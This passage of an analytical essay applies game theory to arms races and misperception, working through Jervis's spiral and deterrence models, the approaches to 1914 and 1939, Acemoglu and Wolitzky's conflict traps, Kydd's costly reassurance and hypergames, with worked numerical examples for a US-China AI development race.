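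Interim returns can work the other way if accelerating earns more before AGI arrives, because faster development brings better products to sell. Suppose each country fixes its pace at the outset and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round. The government that puts c at 30 will then accelerate against a restrained rival if doing so earns it more than about 1.6 extra points a round. This extra profit can turn its stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma even if its fear of AGI stays the same.

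*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, is more pessimistic about repetition. It begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, and so do the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a preemptive strike. The two papers may differ because they define defection differently. A country can respond to acceleration by accelerating, but successful sabotage or a first strike may leave the victim unable to respond. Root does agree with Abraham and colleagues about what could make cooperation possible. When he adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time, conditions for cooperation can appear.

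In a repeated race, rivals can also disagree about how suddenly AGI will come. Suppose both governments put c at 10 and agree on everything else. If one thinks there is a 20 percent chance of AGI arriving before it could respond to cheating, it sees a race in which restraint can last, while if the other puts that chance at 80 percent, it sees a prisoner's dilemma and expects any agreement to fail.

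## Europe before the two world wars: two opposite mistakes about a rival

The American political scientist Robert Jervis based his patterns for two opposite mistakes on the approach to war in 1914 and in the 1930s. Governments may mistake a frightened rival for an aggressor, or mistake an aggressor for a rival that concessions will satisfy. His 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* aimed to show that leaders misjudge other states in detectable patterns, as Domsalla notes in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*. Jervis used ordinary game tables, but his two mistakes correspond closely to mutual false suspicion and false trust.

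### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) starts from a stag hunt among states, in which cooperating means disarming. No authority can enforce promises between states, so a state will arm if it doubts that the others will disarm, even though it would rather not.

Jervis adds a problem that Rousseau's hunters did not have, the security dilemma: many of the steps by which one state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a window protect a house without threatening the neighbours, but a fleet strong enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open, which Britain needed, could also raid another country's coast and cut off its colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while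 no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German navy was indeed an instrument against Britain, but the British often overlooked that Germany's trade and colonies were vulnerable to the Royal Navy.

He also found a perceived game written down in a 1903 British army memorandum. It considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The memorandum compared three outcomes, in which only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both build. Since building was better than letting Russia build alone, it favoured building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, so no reasoning from its table could have led the British staff to mutual restraint. The French planners of 1940 made the opposite mistake when they left out an enemy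 attack.

In Jervis's view, the dilemma depends most strongly on how badly a state fares when it is exploited, the payoff S. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. In the illustrative AI race with c at 30, a country that held back alone got 14 and needed 53 percent confidence in its rival to hold back. If it got 24 instead, 30 percent would be enough. The rival's aims are the same in both cases, but a less vulnerable country can tolerate more doubt about them.

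### Two models of how wars start

In the **spiral model**, two states want security and could live with each other's aims. Each arms to protect itself, takes the other's arms as a sign of aggression, and relies on threats to keep the peace, which confirm the other's fears. In the **deterrence model**, one state really is an aggressor, and the danger is that it will doubt its opponents' willingness to fight. They may increase that doubt by misjudging its aims and offering compromises that it takes for weakness. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) calls these the World War I and World War II models. According to a teaching handout on MIT OpenCourseWare, in both models a state adopts a policy that leads to war because it wrongly expects the policy to make the other side comply.

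In hypergame terms, the spiral model describes two states that each wrongly suspect the other of wanting to exploit them. A threat cannot deter the rival from exploiting anyone, because the rival never wanted to. It only makes the rival think the first state is less likely to hold back, which pushes the rival towards defecting. A concession makes the rival think the first state is more likely to hold back.

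In the deterrence model, each state misjudges the other. The state that wants peace wrongly trusts the aggressor, and the aggressor wrongly thinks its opponent would rather give way than fight (ranking S above P, as players do in the game of chicken). Concessions strengthen the aggressor's mistake. *Deterrence and Perception*, another of Jervis's essays, explains that a threat depends on how much harm the target thinks the other side can inflict and how likely it thinks that harm is. It therefore attributes the failure of deterrence to differing beliefs about either one.

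In the AI example, suppose the government that put c at 10 thinks there is a probability r that its rival would notice cheating and match it in time. Cheating is then worth 66 − 16r, against 60 for mutual restraint, so the government holds back if r is above 0.375. Each concession that lowers its estimate of r brings it closer to cheating. But no value of r will restrain a government that prefers open competition to mutual restraint, because it would rather have its cheating matched than keep to mutual restraint.

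Another political scientist, Stephen Van Evera, complains in *Three Types of Spirals* that Jervis never spelled out the elements of a spiral. He distinguishes spirals that begin in misperception from those that begin in the security dilemma, in which a state knowingly takes protective measures that also threaten others. The second kind can begin without any false belief about the rival, because too little confidence in it is enough. Andrew Kydd has since examined the spiral model as a formal game and criticized it on other grounds.

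### 1914

Leaders before the First World War believed that attack had the advantage. Bismarck's wars had been quick and decisive, with fairly small losses, and most governments expected the next to be the same. Both sides thought that whoever moved first could push deep enough to disrupt the other's mobilization, and each knew that the other thought so. Germany lay between France and Russia and could not hold off both, so it planned to defeat one quickly and then turn on the other. Jervis argues that even a Germany content with its borders would almost have had to adopt such a plan. France and Russia, in turn, had to deny Germany the ability to carry it out, which made Germany less secure.

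German leaders saw a choice between "world power or decline" and believed that their position would weaken with time. They expected Britain to stay neutral and had some hope of keeping France and even Russia out of a war. British officials disagreed about what Germany wanted. Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office argued for suspicion in a memorandum, and Thomas Sanderson wrote a rebuttal. In 1988, Jervis thought it was still impossible to say whether the view that guided British policy was correct.

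Historians have long disputed whether Germany started the war deliberately to become a world power or backed Austria only to save a weakening ally. Jervis finds the question somewhat misleading, because German leaders who believed in the offensive saw war as the best route to either goal. In a later article, he also doubts that misreading intentions in July 1914 was decisive. The Germans would probably have gone to war even if they had known they would face Britain, France and Russia together. Britain could not have safely allowed another German victory in Europe, whatever Germany's goals.

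Hostility can rise even when the spiral model does not apply. The United States and Japan exchanged threats throughout the 1930s, but Jervis holds that the threats mostly revealed a conflict that already existed. Japan would risk defeat rather than give up its dominance of China, and the United States would fight rather than accept that dominance.

Whether 1914 was a case of mutual false suspicion depends on Germany's aims. If Germany wanted only security, it was. If Germany wanted to dominate Europe, the British who suspected this perceived the game accurately. On the evidence Jervis reviews, it is easier to show that leaders misjudged the war itself than that they misjudged each other's aims. Everyone expected a short war. Jervis thinks the German, Austrian and Russian emperors would presumably have made concessions to avoid the war if they had known it would last four years, and that the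 leaders of Britain and France probably would have too.

In the payoff table's terms, the governments overrated both T and P. A government that overrates what it can win by moving first may rank T above R when a better-informed one would rank R above T. A government in an AI race would make the same mistake if it put c at 10 when the true figure was 30. Two governments can both make this mistake while reading each other's aims correctly, and reassurance about aims would not correct it.

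### The 1930s

British leaders in the 1930s thought that skilful conciliation could have prevented the First World War, and they did not want to provoke a second war with a Germany they saw as no real threat. They were therefore disposed to believe that Hitler wanted only to correct limited and legitimate grievances. Like the French, they also expected defence to dominate any future war, as it had in the trenches. This made a relaxed military posture seem safe and suggested that no sane German leader would risk a bid for the Continent. The French saw Germany as more of a threat throughout. Jervis judges that the British policy was well designed for a Germany that accepted the status quo, and that it "helped destroy Europe" because Germany did not.

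In the AI example of false trust, North learned of its mistake after one move. Britain took years, partly because German rearmament did not look like a single defection. False trust can last when the rival defects in steps that each have an innocent explanation. An aggressor needs defensive forces too, if only to protect one frontier while it attacks across another. Germany's new western fortifications could pass for a precaution, but according to Churchill, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that once they were finished, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could no longer enter German territory and would change their foreign policies. By January 1939, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, questioned the defensive explanation. When Mussolini told him that Hitler was arming for defence, he replied that no combination of powers could now attack Germany successfully,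 and asked why it wanted more weapons.

Hitler misread his opponents as well. In the summer of 1939 he doubted that Britain would fight, and in the spring of 1940 he expected it to make peace. The second belief was less foolish than it now looks, since the British cabinet spent two days, as France was falling, debating whether to open talks.

Scholars disagree about whether firmness in the 1930s would have prevented the war. A. J. P. Taylor portrayed Hitler as an opportunist whom Western leaders misled by their acquiescence. On that reading, Hitler's preferences were something like those in the prisoner's dilemma, and a credible threat in time could have deterred him. Jervis remarks that this is almost the only view of Hitler on which deterrence could have worked. He himself thinks war was inevitable because both sides preferred fighting to making the concessions that peace required. Hitler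 would then have ranked P above R, which makes the game a deadlock. On this view, the appeasers' false trust did not cause the war. If Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would still have fought, but earlier, when the balance was in their favour. The World War II model therefore fits the Second World War rather badly. Jervis concedes that both models only approximate the cases that inspired them.

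Being right about Hitler also doesn't show who had reasoned well. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, concluded soon after Hitler took power that Germany would rearm as fast as possible to overturn the status quo. He explained this by saying that he "knew the Germans better". Jervis finds it unclear whether Vansittart had better evidence than the colleagues who disagreed with him.

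### Habits that change the game a leader sees

People fit new evidence to what they already believe. Before the Spanish-American War, President McKinley gave Spain what he thought was a strong warning that he might intervene in Cuba. Spanish officials were more worried about American aid to the Cuban rebels, so they studied the parts of his speech about aid and skimmed the paragraphs McKinley thought vital. Leaders also find threatening motives in acts that a disinterested observer would call at least partly cooperative. Jervis gives the example of John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, who viewed Khrushchev's arms cuts in the mid-1950s this way.

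This habit keeps a government believing in whichever game it first thought it was playing. Suppose it puts the probability that its rival is aggressive at 0.6, and the rival then cuts its forces, which a peaceable rival is four times as likely to do as an aggressive one. Bayes' rule lowers the probability to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 4), or about 0.27. A government that explains the cut as a trick, and thinks both kinds of rival equally likely to try it, stays at 0.6 and continues to mistake a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma. The British made the reverse error in the 1930s. They knew that expansionist states existed but did not think Hitler's Germany was one, according to a summary at adambrown.info of Jervis's *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968).

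The same summary lists a tendency to see other states as more centralized and coordinated than they are. Governments are often divided and sometimes don't control their own forces. Jervis observes in *Psychology and Security* that the American government spends at least as much time negotiating with itself as with other countries. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, he recounts how a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. An American who assumed that Khrushchev had ordered it could easily have concluded that he wanted a fight. Seeing a plan behind accidents and the acts of subordinates generally makes a stag hunt look like a prisoner's dilemma. The same tendency can have the opposite effect when a government mistakes one conciliatory minister's assurances for the policy of a whole state.

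Leaders also assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that the NATO treaty threatened no one but aggressors. He said that any nation that objected should consider the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." The next year, as American troops advanced towards the Chinese border in Korea, he said that China would not intervene because it understood that the United States was no threat to it. When China did intervene, American leaders attributed the decision to unremitting hostility.

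Acheson's reasoning was sound within the game he perceived. Suppose A has the stag hunt order and believes that B knows it. If B also had the stag hunt order, B would expect A to cooperate and would cooperate too, so A concludes that B must be an aggressor if B defects. The inference fails when B does not know A's preferences, and in 1950 China had little reason to trust American intentions. A has made the level-1 assumption that B sees the same game. Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense, explained Senator Henry Jackson's views similarly, saying that the United States should build up arms when in doubt about Soviet intentions because the worst result would be wasted money. This ignores the possibility that the Soviet Union might arm out of fear. Many Americans came to allow for that possibility, and by the mid-1970s 36 percent of military officers thought Soviet motives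 were mainly defensive.

A government can also be too ready to see fear in a rival. In the 1930s, the British were so aware that a state may arm because it feels insecure that they treated an aggressor as a nervous defender of the status quo. They thought they were in a stag hunt when the game was at least as bad as a prisoner's dilemma.

On balance, Jervis thinks states exaggerate hostility more often than they underestimate it. This is an informed judgment rather than a count of cases. He notes that scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relations, so they know little about how accurately states at peace perceive each other. A state's intentions may also remain uncertain even after its archives open.

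### Attack, defence and four possible worlds

The harm suspicion does depends partly on the weapons. One of the two variables Jervis singles out is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to hold one's own. Where defence has the advantage, a state can offset a rival's build-up with a smaller one, so an arms race tends to die down. Where attack has the advantage, waiting for clear evidence is too dangerous, and in a crisis both sides may have reason to strike first.

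The other variable is whether observers can tell forces meant for defence from forces meant for attack. If they can, a state that wants only security can buy weapons that threaten no one, and similar states will recognize that it shares their aim. An aggressor has to buy offensive weapons, which warns other states.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell the two apart** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states must arm and act like aggressors | A security dilemma, but states may find compatible ways to be safe |
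| **Observers can tell the two apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thinks the top right cell comes closest to most periods of history. States have sometimes tried to move towards the bottom right. Under the 1922 Washington Naval Conference agreements, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, apart from Hawaii. This left the Japanese fleet too small to win far from home, and an American fleet would have had to cross the ocean without well-protected bases. For nuclear powers, the bottom right would mean relying on submarine-launched missiles, which can retaliate against cities but are not the main weapon against the other side's submarines.

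Offensive and defensive weapons are often hard to tell apart in practice. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft weapons, which seem purely defensive.

Europe before 1914 resembled the top left cell because of what its leaders believed. Trench warfare soon showed that defence had an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis claims that Europe would have been in the doubly stable world if its leaders had understood the technology they had. That claim is hard to reconcile with his remark in the same article that nobody could have told offensive from defensive forces in Europe for most of the period after 1871. If that remark is right, the top right cell describes Europe better. By 1988 he was also less sure that understanding the weapons would have changed the outcome, because Germany's fear that time was running out did not depend entirely on faith in the offensive.

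In the payoff table, an advantage for defence raises S and lowers T. Being able to tell defensive from offensive postures changes no payoff directly, but it lets a state with stag hunt preferences show that it has them. An AI race looks unfavourable on both counts if a small lead can become decisive. A state that holds back alone then loses a great deal, and a government that wants to dominate would buy much the same chips and train much the same models as one that only fears domination.

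### Choosing a policy without knowing the rival

Jervis argues that believers in the two models disagree mostly about a particular rival's intentions, and less about how wars start in general. Threats drive a frightened rival to arm further, while concessions encourage an aggressor. Sometimes either policy works and sometimes neither does, but often one works and the other makes things worse, according to the MIT OpenCourseWare handout.

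Governments have tried direct ways of finding out which kind of rival they face. The British often discussed asking Hitler what he wanted, and the United States did ask Stalin shortly after the Second World War. One historian believed that even the most anti-Russian minister in Disraeli's cabinet in the 1870s would have been reassured by reading the czar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. But a government that knew its rival was reading its telegrams could write them to deceive.

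One argument is that leaders need not find out whether a rival wants war. If it does, conciliation cannot prevent war, and if it does not, a belligerent policy will do no harm. Jervis accepts that a rival's drive to war is sometimes beyond influence, as Hitler's was, but thinks leaders have used this argument so often that it deserves suspicion. The claim that belligerence does no harm also assumes that a peaceful rival cannot be frightened into fighting, which contradicts the spiral model.

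He advises a state that remains unsure to choose a policy that will not fail disastrously if its assumptions are wrong. The policy should combine threats and an apparent willingness to fight with promises and a credible willingness to consider the other side's interests. It should avoid deterrence that starts a spiral with a rival whose differences can be bridged, and conciliation that emboldens one planning to attack. In his 1978 article he adds practical measures, such as inspection and dividing a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats.

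In the AI example, one such policy is to hold back while promising to match any acceleration. A rival with the stag hunt order can then get the outcome it likes best, if it is confident enough that the restraint is real. A rival with the prisoner's dilemma order will also hold back if it thinks the chance of being matched is above 37.5 percent. The policy does not work against a rival that prefers racing to mutual restraint, and a frightened rival may notice the threat and ignore the promise. Jervis admitted that neither decision-makers nor academics had fully worked out how to send both messages at once.

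## How one misread move can start a lasting spiral

Two rivals with stag hunt preferences can start racing even if neither began with a false belief about the other. One only has to mistake the other's cooperative act for a hostile one. A local commander may go further than the leaders intended, or a routine deployment may look like preparation for an attack. The side that misread the act retaliates, and the other, which knows only that it cooperated and suffered for it, retaliates too.

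Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) model this sequence formally in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, a chapter of a handbook on the economics of conflict. They define mistrust as uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities, misperception as misreading a rival's move, and misunderstanding as a side's uncertainty about what its rival saw or how much its rival now trusts it. They argue that earlier writers neglected misunderstanding, and that it largely determines whether a spiral ends.

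### How much mistrust peace can survive

Every player in the model is either normal or bad. A normal player has stag hunt payoffs, with 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. Defecting against a cooperator gives g, which is less than 1, and cooperating with a defector gives −l. A bad player always defects, as a player with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would.

| Normal player's payoff | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
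|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 1 | −l |
| **Defects** | g | 0 |

Suppose both players move at once, and let m be a normal player's mistrust, the probability it assigns to the rival being bad. If normal rivals cooperate, cooperating is worth (1 − m) − ml and defecting is worth (1 − m)g, so cooperating is at least as good when m is at most (1 − g)/(1 − g + l). With g and l both at 0.5, this cutoff is 0.5. Raising only g to 0.8 lowers it to 0.29, and raising only l to 2 lowers it to 0.2.

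On this scale, the payoffs of 60, 46, 30 and 14 from the earlier AI race example with c = 30 become 1, 0.53, 0 and −0.53, so g and l are both 0.53. The cutoff is 0.47, which matches the result from RAND's formulas.

Peace requires both players' mistrust to be below the cutoff. Suppose A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B is bad. A defects. B knows what A thinks, so it expects the defection and defects too, even though it is certain that A is normal. This reasoning depends on beliefs being common knowledge (B knows how much A mistrusts it, A knows that B knows, and so on), which Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume throughout this part of the model. The result is the same whether A's 60 percent is a sound estimate or a prejudice.

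Low mistrust on both sides makes peace possible but does not guarantee it, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium when both players move at once, as in any stag hunt.

### One false alarm

Now let A move first and B respond to what it sees. A cooperative move looks like a defection with probability π, while a real defection always looks like one. If B sees a defection, either A is bad, or A is normal and B has misread the move. By Bayes' rule, B's mistrust rises from m to m/(m + (1 − m)π). If m and π are both 10 percent, it rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 53 percent. That is above the 50 percent cutoff, so B defects even if A cooperated.

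A more reliable observer would react even more strongly. If B misreads only 2 percent of cooperative moves, the same alarm raises its mistrust to 85 percent, because a reliable alarm is seldom false. If B misreads 12 percent, its mrust rises only to 48 percent and it does not retaliate. B stops retaliating at an error rate of about 11 percent, so the chance that a peaceful first move brings retaliation rises with the error rate up to that point and then drops to zero. Acemoglu and Wolitzky credit the political scientist James Fearon with emphasizing that moderately reliable signals do the most harm.

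All this assumes that B knows how often it misreads its rival. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found widespread overconfidence, though two minutes of training reduced it significantly. If such officials also overrate their warning systems, they will retaliate too readily. An official who thinks the instruments err 2 percent of the time, when they actually err 12 percent of the time, will put the chance of a bad rival after a warning at 85 percent instead of 48.

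Moving in turn gives the first player an advantage. If A moves first and expects B to copy whatever it sees, A gains nothing by defecting, since B will defect in reply and both will get 0. Cooperating has an expected payoff of (1 − π)[(1 − m) − ml] − πl. This is positive when m is below (1 − π(1 + l))/((1 − π)(1 + l)), which is 63 percent when π is 10 percent and l is 0.5. This threshold does not depend on the temptation g. A player can cooperate despite more mistrust when moving first than when moving simultaneously, provided misreadings are rare enough (below one in three in this example).

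This second cutoff limits the damage from the false alarm. B retaliates once, but when its turn comes to lead, its mistrust is 53 percent, below the cutoff of 63 percent, so it cooperates. A sees this and cooperates as well. Unless more misreadings follow, there is no further retaliation.

### Whether the other side knows

Acemoglu and Wolitzky repeat the game indefinitely to find out when an episode lasts. The players take turns leading, and each player's type is fixed. To keep the analysis simple, Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that players care only about the current round, so nobody cooperates just as an experiment, and that players learn about each other only from the moves each makes when leading.

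Suppose A and B are both normal, each starts with 10 percent mistrust, and π is 2 percent. The cutoff for leading with cooperation is then 66 percent. A leads with cooperation and B misreads it. B's mistrust rises to 85 percent, so it defects in reply and again when it leads the second round.

If A knows that B misread the first move, the damage is short-lived. A expects B to defect whether B is normal or bad, so A learns nothing from the defection and its mistrust stays at 10 percent. A defects in return, since that is its best response, but opens the third round by cooperating again. B has a 98 percent chance of reading this move correctly, and if it does, it knows that A is normal, because bad players never cooperate. If B misreads again, A keeps trying. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two normal players who always know of each other's misreadings eventually reach a lasting peace.

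If A does not know about the misreading, its effect can be permanent. A sees B defect in the second round and has three possible explanations: B may be bad, B may have misread A's first move, or A may have just misread B's. A normal B would appear to defect for either of the last two reasons with probability 1 − 0.98², or about 4 percent. A's mistrust therefore rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04), or 74 percent. That is above the 66 percent threshold, so A leads the third round by defecting. Because B had itself defected, it expected this from a normal A as much as from a bad one, so it learns nothing and its mistrust stays at 85 percent. From then on neither side learns anything from the other's moves, and both defect forever.

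Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this a conflict trap. Neither player reasoned badly, and both allowed for the chance that B had misread A's move. But knowing that misreadings happen in general did not help them, because A needed to know that this one had happened.

The trap can form only at the start of the relationship. If B had read A's first move correctly, it would have known for certain that A was normal and could have forgiven any number of apparent defections afterwards. In this example, the chance of a trap between two normal players is therefore the chance of one early misreading, 2 percent. The trap disappears if misreadings are more common than about 3 percent, because A's mistrust after the second round then stays below the cutoff for leading, and A tries again.

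Disputes about who started a conflict are often a sign that each side remembers a different history. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give the example of Taiwan. At a security conference in 2022, the American defense secretary said China had changed its policy and the United States had not, while the Chinese defense minister said Taiwanese independence forces and outsiders were changing the status quo. Most Americans saw House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to the island that year as consistent with existing policy, but China saw it as a serious escalation.

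In the third version of the model, players remember only the rival's latest move. A generation that inherits a feud may be in this position, knowing that the feud exists but not how it began. Someone who sees a defection in the tenth round knows that a misreading in any of the ten rounds could have caused it, so the defection is weaker evidence that the rival is bad. With π at 2 percent, an apparent defection raises mistrust to 85 percent in the first round, 74 percent in the second and 65 percent in the third. The last figure is just below the 66 percent threshold, so the next player to lead cooperates whatever it has seen, and peace lasts until the next misreading.

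The result is a cycle, and better observation does little to shorten the time spent in conflict. In the table, initial mistrust is fixed at 10 percent and g and l at 0.5.

| Chance of misreading a cooperative move | Mistrust after an alarm in round one | Rounds between fresh starts | Rounds in which a normal pair has a defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 3 | 3.9% |
| 1% | 92% | 6 | 3.4% |
| 0.5% | 96% | 12 | 3.2% |

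Cutting misreadings by three quarters reduces the time spent in conflict by less than a fifth. However rare misreadings become, the share of time in conflict never falls below about 2.8 percent, because as they become rarer, each one does more damage to trust and the damage lasts longer.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's main example of a cycle is Colombia, where the Liberal and Conservative parties fought a series of civil wars between 1851 and 1902 and then coexisted fairly peacefully for about four decades. Their worst war followed the murder of the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán in 1948, which set off riots that Conservatives saw as a Liberal move against them. Hard-line leaders negotiated a power-sharing agreement in 1957, which suggests that the parties stopped fighting without becoming more moderate. The case fits the model but does not test it, because Conservatives also feared that the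 Liberals were growing popular enough to shut them out of power for good, and that fear could lead a party to start a war without misreading anything.

### How rare such spirals are

Andrew Kydd, whose work Acemoglu and Wolitzky build on, reached a more reassuring conclusion. Jervis had attributed much of the growth of suspicion between states to psychological bias. Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) shows that a military build-up rationally raises other states' fears even without such bias. But rational states also take account of good news. In a 2005 book, Kydd concluded that spirals between two states that want only security are probably a small proportion of conflicts, especially as information improves. Most lasting conflicts would then involve at least one state that really is aggressive.

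Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this holds when the game is played once, but not when players with short memories play it repeatedly. When misreadings are rarer, fewer spirals start, but each spiral lasts longer. They see their result as closer to the view of realists such as John Mearsheimer, who expect conflict between peaceful states to be common.

The example allows a rough check of both claims. If 10 percent of players are bad, 19 percent of pairs contain at least one bad player, and these pairs are always in conflict. The other 81 percent are normal pairs. With full memory and π at 2 percent, one in fifty normal pairs falls into a permanent trap, and these traps make up about 8 percent of all permanent conflicts. This share shrinks towards zero as misreadings become rarer, as Kydd said it would. With one-round memory, normal pairs account for about 14 percent of the rounds with conflict,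 and still 11 percent when misreadings are extremely rare. So Kydd is wrong about the trend in this version, though the share is still small.

If a player who cooperates with a defector loses 4 instead of 0.5, about half of all conflict is between normal players, given one-round memory and very rare misreadings. Jervis also thought that the exploited side's payoff mattered most. People who believe that coming second in an AI race would be ruinous are in effect claiming that this loss, l, is high.

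The other change is to let mistrust be inaccurate. The calculation above assumed that players who put the chance of a bad rival at 10 percent were right on average. If only 2 percent of players are bad but everyone still believes the figure is 10 percent, normal pairs fall into traps just as often, while genuine conflicts become much rarer. About a third of the permanent conflicts are then tragic. Kydd's conclusion therefore depends on states knowing roughly how many aggressors there are. If, as Jervis thought, states exaggerate hostility more often than they underestimate it, spirals are more common than Kydd's argument suggests.

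Patience can make a spiral less likely. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's players care only about the present round, but real governments think about how a rival will respond later. Balsgaard's doctoral thesis, *Arms Races and War* (2016), models states that repeatedly decide whether to acquire nuclear weapons. Each state fears being left behind by an aggressive rival, as in the spiral model, but it also fears provoking a peaceful one into a race that neither wants. This second fear can hold back even aggressive states, which Balsgaard offers as an explanation for why so few countries have built nuclear weapons.

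In his model, adding more states that would never arm makes cooperation less likely, because an aggressive state then has less reason to expect that anyone will match it. In a game played only once, by contrast, such states make an arms race less likely.

### Reassurance that costs something

A state that wants peace can also try to prove it by taking a risk that an aggressor would not take. Kydd calls this reassurance. A concession with no military value proves nothing, since an aggressor would make it just as readily. The concession has to be risky enough that an aggressor would refuse to make it, but not so risky that it leaves the state open to ruin, because a peaceful state would refuse that too.

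Kydd developed this in a two-round game, and the payoffs used above show how wide the gap is. Suppose g and l are 0.5, a bad player gets 1.5 by defecting against a cooperator, and each side thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other is bad. In a single round, nobody would cooperate. In two rounds, a normal player might cooperate first and continue only if the other side also cooperated. Whether this works depends on the stakes of the first round relative to the second.

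- If the first round matters less than 1.2 times as much as the second, a bad player does better by cooperating at first and exploiting the trust later, so cooperation proves nothing.
- If it matters more than 4 times as much, a normal player finds the opening risk too great and defects.
- Between these values, normal players cooperate, bad players defect, and each side learns what the other is.

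The range narrows as mistrust grows, and with these payoffs it closes at about 83 percent.

*Signaling under the Security Dilemma* tested Kydd's game with human players in a laboratory. Costly cooperation changed their beliefs and behaviour in the directions Kydd predicted. But wasteful competition remained common even when both players had peaceful preferences, and low initial trust reduced cooperation more than his theory implied.

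Acemoglu and Wolitzky discuss another kind of reassurance, an act so distinctive that the other side is unlikely to misread it. Their example is Nelson Mandela wearing the jersey of South Africa's rugby team at the 1995 World Cup, when many people still associated it with apartheid. Reassurance is easier in their model than in Kydd's because bad players never cooperate, even as a trick, so one correctly read cooperative move permanently settles whether a player is bad. The model therefore allows false suspicion but not false trust, such as the trust some British leaders placed in Hitler when he seemed to behave well for a few years.

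### What hypergames add

Economists use Bayesian games, in which players are unsure of each other's preferences and update by Bayes' rule, far more than hypergames. In theory, one can rewrite a simple hypergame as a Bayesian game. Mutual false suspicion becomes a game between two normal players who are each 100 percent certain that the other is bad. An overlooked option becomes one that a player believes has no chance of being available.

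Most Bayesian models rule out such beliefs, however, because they assume that players start with the same probabilities and differ only in what they have since observed. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Kydd finds it hard to see why rational states would draw different conclusions from the same public information, though he grants that they might for psychological reasons. He therefore supposes that each state collects private intelligence, which can mislead it. Crowe and Sanderson, by contrast, disagreed about Germany while working in the same Foreign Office. A hypergame can simply specify that two people saw the same evidence and believed different things.

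The two approaches also differ in how they handle surprise. Suppose A and B are normal, A puts the chance that B is bad at 10 percent, and A is certain that a normal B would trust it. In fact B suspects A, so this is a level-1 hypergame. If both move at once and see each other's moves correctly, A cooperates and B defects. A believed that B would defect only if it were bad, so it concludes that B is certainly bad, much as American leaders read China's intervention in Korea.

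Now suppose A had allowed a 20 percent chance that a normal B would suspect it and defect. After the defection, A's mistrust rises only to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 36 percent. That is below the 50 percent cutoff, so A can give B another chance if it thinks B's fears have eased. Kydd's 1997 model includes doubt about what the rival believes as well as what it wants, because he found that he could not reproduce Jervis's spiral without both. The leader in the hypergame leaves out doubt about the rival's beliefs, but the Bayesian calculation shows that even a modest allowance for it can keep mistrust below the cutoff.

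Common knowledge of B's suspicion would not have helped here, because A would have defected too. B would then never have seen the cooperation that proved A's preferences.

Bayesian models describe how beliefs change better than the basic hypergame does. They include a rule for learning, allow for degrees of doubt, and can show that a 2 percent error rate leads to a trap where a 10 percent rate does not. The basic hypergame has no learning rule, so it identifies when a player will be surprised but not what the player will believe afterwards.

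Hypergames need only rankings, whereas the mistrust cutoff depends on the value of g, and a historian can seldom tell whether that was 0.5 or 0.8. Hypergames also handle options that a player never considered, such as the attack through the Ardennes, which the French staff would not have discovered however much they updated their beliefs. Trencsenyi and colleagues add that probabilistic models only partly explain why players come to see a situation differently. Hypergames do not explain this, but they require an analyst to write down each side's view of the situation separately, including its errors.

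When two rivals in a race know of each other's options, the Bayesian model is usually the better tool, and the hypergame is useful for checking its assumptions. The two models agree on the conflict trap, where, as at a hypergame equilibrium, nothing ever surprises either side into reconsidering.

### When more information helps

Better sensors can make matters worse between two normal players. In the example, with full memory, a misreading leads to one retaliation when the error rate is 10 percent but to permanent conflict when it is 2 percent. A government that improved its surveillance of a rival without doing anything else would therefore have fewer brief conflicts but accept a small risk of a permanent one.

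Lowering mistrust has no such drawback. If the players in the trap had begun with 5 percent mistrust instead of 10, B's defection in the second round would have raised A's mistrust to only 57 percent. A would then have opened the third round by cooperating, and B would probably have read the move correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that conflict disappears in the short-memory version only if mistrust and misreadings both become rare.

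Telling the other side how one has read its moves may help more than either, because once both sides know about a misreading, the conflict it causes is short rather than lasting. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this may be among the greatest achievements of international organizations, though they admit that removing all misunderstanding would take a great deal of communication. A mediator that only wants peace may fail, because it would tell both sides not to fight whatever it knew, so its assurances carry no information. According to research that Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite, a mediator that leans towards one side and tolerates an occasional conflict can be more useful.

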